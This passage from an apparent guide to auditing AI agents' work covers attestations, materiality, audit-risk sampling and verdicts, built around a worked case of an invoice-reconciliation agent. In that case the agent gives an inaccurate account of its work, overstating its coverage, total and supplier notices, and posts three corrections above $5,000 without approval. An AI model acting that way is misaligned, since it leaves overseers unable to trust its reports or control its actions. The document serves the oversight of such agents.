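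A reviewer's decision must also take effect. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still let the action go ahead. If the finance manager rejects a correction, the accounting system should block it.

### A sample attestation

Mathematicians who review AI-written proofs have developed a useful model for attestations. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a project that asks reviewers to state what they covered, any conflicts of interest, how much AI helped them, and what remains uncertain. Reviewers can use AI, but an identifiable person must check the mathematics closely enough to take responsibility for the final judgment. The statement of coverage matters because some reviews check individual lemmas, while others concentrate on the structure of the proof or the exposition.

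An attestation about the invoice corrections could read:

> I conclude that the ledger holds a posting for each of the 40 corrections the agent reported on April 6, and that each one brings the ledger to the amount that the order and delivery record support. The corrections total $81,600. The agent reported $84,000.
>
> I examined all 40 postings in the accounting system's journal, which I exported myself on April 14, and the orders and delivery records for those invoices. A script written by an AI model calculated the correct amounts. I recalculated ten of them by hand and found no differences.
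>
> I did not examine the other invoices or the notices to suppliers. I did not test whether the warehouse counted the deliveries correctly, so a wrong delivery record would make the correction wrong too. I give no opinion on whether the agent had authority to post the corrections.
>
> I did not set up the agent or assign it this job. I report to the finance manager, whose department uses it.
>
> Helen Marsh, accounts payable supervisor, April 15

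Marsh works for the department whose ledger she is checking, so she is not independent. The statement discloses this, and a bank that wants an independent opinion will have to ask someone else. The finance manager, not Marsh, must decide whether the three corrections above $5,000 should stay in the ledger, and must sign for that decision separately.

The company should keep the exported journal, the script and the ten hand calculations with the statement so that someone else can repeat the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions that such a file shows what informed a conclusion but doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient or that the logged content was true.

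## How much to check and how to report the result

Helen Marsh checked the agent's 40 corrections but none of the 1,160 invoices it left unchanged. At ten minutes each, checking those by hand would take about five working weeks. Whether that is worth doing depends on how large an error would have to be to change what the company does, and on how much risk of missing one the company will accept.

### Deciding in advance which errors matter

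Materiality is the size or kind of error that would change the decision of someone relying on the output, so nobody can set it without knowing that decision. Suppose the finance manager will use the corrected ledger to close the March books and pay suppliers. A $300 error wouldn't change either decision, but a $30,000 error probably would.

Some accountants start by treating errors below 5% as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, accepts this only as a first step and says that relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error may still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement, or conceals an unlawful transaction. Materiality also depends on how precisely the figure can be known, so a $2,400 mistake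 is more serious in the total of 40 postings, which anyone can add up, than in a forecast of $1 million in savings.

Some errors in an agent's work matter whatever their size, such as an unauthorized payment, bank details sent to the wrong supplier, or a report of a check that never ran. An unauthorized payment of $50 costs the company little, but it shows that nothing stopped the agent from making it, and the next one could be for $50,000.

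Auditors set materiality when they plan the audit. The American standard AU-C 320, excerpted in INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, also has them set lower amounts for particular items where a smaller error could influence users. A checker who has already found $9,000 of errors might be tempted to put the limit at $10,000, so the company should write its limits down before anyone opens a log. Suppose it chooses these:

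| Error | Material if |
|---|---|
| Wrong amounts left in the ledger | They add up to more than $10,000, without offsetting increases against decreases |
| Invoices left out of the work | They are more than 1% of the invoices in scope |
| Wrong total in the work report | It is off by more than 5% |
| No notice to a supplier | The change to the supplier's bill exceeds $2,000 |
| An action without authority | Always |
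| A report of work that the agent didn't do | Always |

### From the accepted risk to the amount of checking

Auditors split the risk of approving bad work into parts. With the definitions in the PCAOB's *AS 1101* adapted to an agent, the parts are:

- Inherent risk: the agent makes a material error, before considering any controls.
- Control risk: the company's controls fail to prevent or catch that error.
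- Detection risk: the checker's own tests miss it.

Multiplying them gives the audit risk, which is the risk that a material error gets past everyone:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the company accepts an audit risk of 5%. It has no track record for the agent, so it plans as if there will be a material error and sets inherent risk at 100%. Its controls, such as the comparisons the harness makes before accepting the work, stop about half of such errors, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 5% / (100% × 50%), or 10%.

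The company should measure the 50% rather than guess it. It can plant errors in a test run and count how many the controls stop. If nobody has tested the controls, the checker should assume a control risk of 100%, which lowers the permitted detection risk to 5%.

The version of the model in *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, splits detection risk in two because auditors also run broader tests. For example, the checker could compare March's total purchases with those of earlier months. If this comparison would miss a material error 30% of the time, the checks on individual invoices could be allowed a 33% risk of missing it (5% / (50% × 30%)). The PCAOB cautions that the model isn't meant as a formula covering every factor.

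The 5% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all jobs rather than of approved jobs. Suppose the company runs 100 jobs under these assumptions. The controls catch the error in 50 of them, and someone fixes it. The checker catches 45 of the other 50 errors and approves the five remaining bad jobs along with the 50 corrected ones. Five of the 55 approved jobs, or 9%, therefore contain a material error.

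### How many invoices to check

A program can easily compare every invoice with its order, so sampling is mainly for checks that need a person, such as reading a blurred delivery record. Before sampling, the checker defines an exception, which here is a difference of more than $5 that the agent didn't report. The checker also chooses a confidence level and the highest acceptable rate of exceptions. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, suggests a confidence level of 90, 95 or 99% and a rate of 5 to 10%.

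If 5% of the invoices are wrong, a randomly chosen invoice is right with a probability of 95%, and 59 such invoices are all right with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A checker who finds no exception in 59 invoices can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the invoices are wrong. The general formula for the number of clean items is ln(risk) / ln(1 − limit), rounded up:

| Risk of accepting a bad batch | Limit on the share of wrong invoices | Clean items needed |
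|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 1% | 299 |

With the 10% detection risk from the model, 45 clean invoices are enough for a 5% limit.

A single exception in 59 invoices raises the upper limit on the exception rate, at 95% confidence, from about 5% to about 8%. Auditors look up such limits in tables like McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which gives 7.7% for one exception in 60 and 10.2% for two. A checker who wants to allow for one exception and still support a 5% limit needs 93 invoices from the start. Adding invoices until the result passes has the same flaw as reporting the best of ten runs.

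#### What a clean sample would miss

A 5% limit is too loose for the 1,160 invoices the agent didn't flag, because it allows for 58 wrong ones. Suppose the six discrepancies from the second search total $5,400, an average of $900 each. At that rate, 58 errors would total $52,200, more than five times the company's materiality threshold. A 1% limit allows for about 12 errors totaling $10,400, which is close to the threshold, so the checker needs a sample of about 299.

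The two-search estimate suggests that about ten of the 1,160 invoices contain a hidden error. A random sample of 59 would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't rule them out. The checker would need to sample about 300 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one, because rare errors require large samples. *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of 500 items with five errors, where a 95% chance of including at least one error requires a sample of 225.

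The checker can make better use of the same effort by treating large invoices separately. The PCAOB has auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one whose error alone could exceed the permitted error. Here, a person would check every unflagged invoice above $10,000 and sample the rest.

#### Missing documents and projected errors

If the checker draws an invoice and can't find its delivery record, the verdict on that invoice is "undecidable", but the checker can't replace the invoice with one that is easier to check. The GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024), which covers audits of US federal agencies, counts an item the auditor can't test as an error. In a sample of 59, one missing delivery record would therefore raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 8%, even if the other 58 invoices had no errors.

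The checker also has to project any error onto the invoices outside the sample. One error of $400 in a sample of 59 becomes about $7,900 across 1,160 invoices ($400 × 1,160 / 59). Under the GAO/CIGIE manual, auditors may leave an error out only if they have highly persuasive evidence that it isn't representative, so the checker can't exclude one just by assuming the agent made a one-time mistake.

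The checker knows of six invoice errors, worth $5,400 in total. The two searches suggest about four more among the invoices the agent examined, and the 30 it never opened probably contain about one. If these five average $900, as the six known errors do, the total for all 11 is $9,900. If they average $2,040, as the 40 corrections did, it is $15,600.

The lower figure is just below the $10,000 limit, but the PCAOB notes that when projected errors come close to the permitted amount, the auditor may conclude that the risk of exceeding it is unacceptably high. Correcting the six and checking the 30 would leave about four errors worth between $3,600 and $8,200. The two-search estimate is probably too low, so it would be sensible to search the larger invoices again before the finance manager closes the books.

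### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent

These sample sizes assume random selection. If the checker takes the first 59 invoices on the agent's list, and the agent made more errors toward the end of its run, the sample will understate the error rate. The agent shouldn't choose the sample either.

They also hold only if the checker recognizes every error in the sample. A checker who notices only 80% of errors needs 74 clean invoices instead of 59 to support a 5% limit. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and, in its version of the risk model, assumes that good quality controls have made it negligible. That assumption is hard to defend when a model does the checking, because model judges miss many errors.

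A low measured error rate can mislead if the agent and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose the checker's tests miss only 10% of planted price errors. The agent has already found most of the easy discrepancies, so many of those left may be in scans that it misread. If the checker uses the same model to read the scans, it will misread them too. If there is an even chance that a remaining material error is in one of these scans, the detection risk is 55% (half of 100% plus half of 10%), and the audit risk is 27.5% instead of 5%.

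The multiplication failed because the 10% came from errors that were easier to find than the real ones. A larger sample wouldn't help, since the checker could check all 1,160 invoices and still misread the same scans. A person should read some of the originals, or the checker should use a method that doesn't depend on reading the invoices, such as comparing the ledger with a supplier's own statement.

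### Small error rates add up

A work report can contain many claims that each look safe. Annotators found 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector passed to be unfaithful. If errors are independent, a report with 20 such claims has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.967²⁰) of containing at least one that is unfaithful.

The 3.3% also depends on how often the agent is wrong. About a fifth of the claims in that test were unfaithful. If an agent got half its claims wrong, about 12% of the claims that the same detector passed would be wrong.

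Errors probably aren't independent, though. In the random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found three or more unfaithful claims in 13.1%. If errors fell at random and the same share of reports had at least one, about 1% would have three or more. Longer reports contain more claims, which explains part of the difference, but errors also seem to cluster. If missed errors cluster too, fewer than 49% of the reports will be affected, but those reports will contain more errors. A checker who finds one error should therefore check the rest of that report more carefully.

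Reducing the chance that at least one of the 20 claims is wrong from 49% to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% among claims that pass the check, which is probably unrealistic for claims that take judgment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the depth of checking should depend on the decision the report supports. If only three of the 20 claims affect the decision, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 10%, and a person can recheck three claims much more easily than 20.

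### The verdicts on the invoice report

The table gives the verdict on each of the nine claims, using the company's limits. Two verdicts depend on records that the company doesn't have. Its purchasing and warehouse systems log that the agent's account opened documents, but not which ones, and they don't log searches that find nothing.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence or missing record | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
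| 1. The 1,200 invoices are all those in scope. | Contradicted | The intake log has 1,230. | Yes, the agent left out 2.4% |
| 2. The agent compared each invoice's prices and quantities with its order and delivery record. | Contradicted for the 30 unopened invoices; undecidable for the other 1,200 | Missing: access logs with document numbers, and the model provider's copies of the agent's calls | Yes for the 30; unknown for the rest |
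| 3. No other invoice has a difference of more than $5. | Contradicted | A second search found six, worth $5,400. | Unclear, because the projected total is $9,900 to $15,600 |
| 4. The ledger holds all 40 corrections. | Supported | The posting journal has all 40. | – |
| 5. Each correction has the right amount. | Supported | All 40 match the orders and delivery records. | – |
| 6. The corrections total $84,000. | Contradicted | The journal total is $81,600. | No, the report is off by 2.9% |
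| 7. Every supplier with a discrepancy received a notice. | Contradicted | The gateway delivered 38 notices for 40 corrections, and none for the six missed discrepancies. | No, each bill changes by less than $2,000 |
| 8. The agent had authority for everything it did. | Contradicted | Three postings above $5,000 had no approval. | Yes, whatever the amount |
| 9. The work report mentions every unmatched invoice and every other change. | Undecidable | The journal has no other changes by the agent. Missing: purchasing and warehouse logs of searches that found nothing | Unknown |

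Access logs with document numbers would show which orders the agent opened, and the provider's copies would help show whether it compared them. Zhao's worksheet has a row for gaps like these and the steps that would close them. The company could have both systems log document numbers and failed searches before the April run, although that won't show whether the March claims are true.

An undecided result can also come from too little testing. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) labels an inconclusive result for AI research agents as either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. The company can use this distinction to decide what to do next. More sampling can't settle claim 2, because the record is missing, but more searching could show whether the errors left in the ledger exceed $10,000.

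### Writing the conclusion

Zhao's verdicts apply to individual claims and are not assurance opinions. To reach a conclusion about the whole work report, the checker also has to judge which contradictions matter and how much of the report they affect. Auditors use four forms of conclusion: the unqualified opinion (PCAOB AS 3101) and three departures from it (AS 3105).

| Form | Meaning | Where it would fit the invoices |
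|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statement is fair in every material respect | The 40 corrections are in the ledger at the right amounts. |
| Qualified | It is fair except for a stated matter | The agent had authority for its postings, except for the three above $5,000. |
| Adverse | It is not fair, because material faults affect much of it | The agent's work report as a whole |
| Disclaimer | The checker lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion | Whether the agent compared prices and quantities on the 1,200 invoices |

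An adverse conclusion on the whole work report fits best. The known faults concern which invoices the agent covered, what it missed and what it had permission to do, so removing one sentence wouldn't make the report fair. A more lenient checker might prefer a qualified conclusion, since most of the invoices were on the agent's list and the 40 corrections are right. But a qualified conclusion would mean the report is fair apart from the stated faults, and the checker can't establish this while claim 2 is undecidable for 1,200 invoices. A disclaimer wouldn't be appropriate either, because auditors don't use one to avoid reporting material faults they have found.

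The conclusion should also state its limits. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that records of decisions explicitly state what they do not establish. For the invoices, the checker could write:

> The agent's work report of April 6 does not fairly describe the reconciliation of the March invoices. The agent never opened 30 of the 1,230 invoices in scope. It missed at least six discrepancies, worth $5,400, and posted three corrections above $5,000 without approval. The 40 corrections it reported are in the ledger at the right amounts, but they total $81,600, not $84,000. Two of the 40 suppliers received no notice. I could not determine whether the agent compared prices and quantities on the other 1,200 invoices, because the access logs do not identify the documents it opened. I also could not determine whether it reported every invoice it failed to match, because the company keeps no log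 of failed searches. I reach no conclusion on whether the errors still in the ledger exceed $10,000.

A company that uses this wording internally should call it a conclusion, not an audit opinion, because readers would expect an audit opinion to come from an independent auditor. The company should attach the limits it set in advance, the list of invoices examined, and an explanation of how the checker chose them.

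The finance manager can then have the 30 invoices checked and the six discrepancies corrected, and decide what to do about the three unauthorized postings. If the projected errors are well below $10,000 after a further search, the checker could give an unqualified conclusion on the ledger. The conclusion on the agent's work report would still be adverse, because the corrections don't change what the agent did on April 6.
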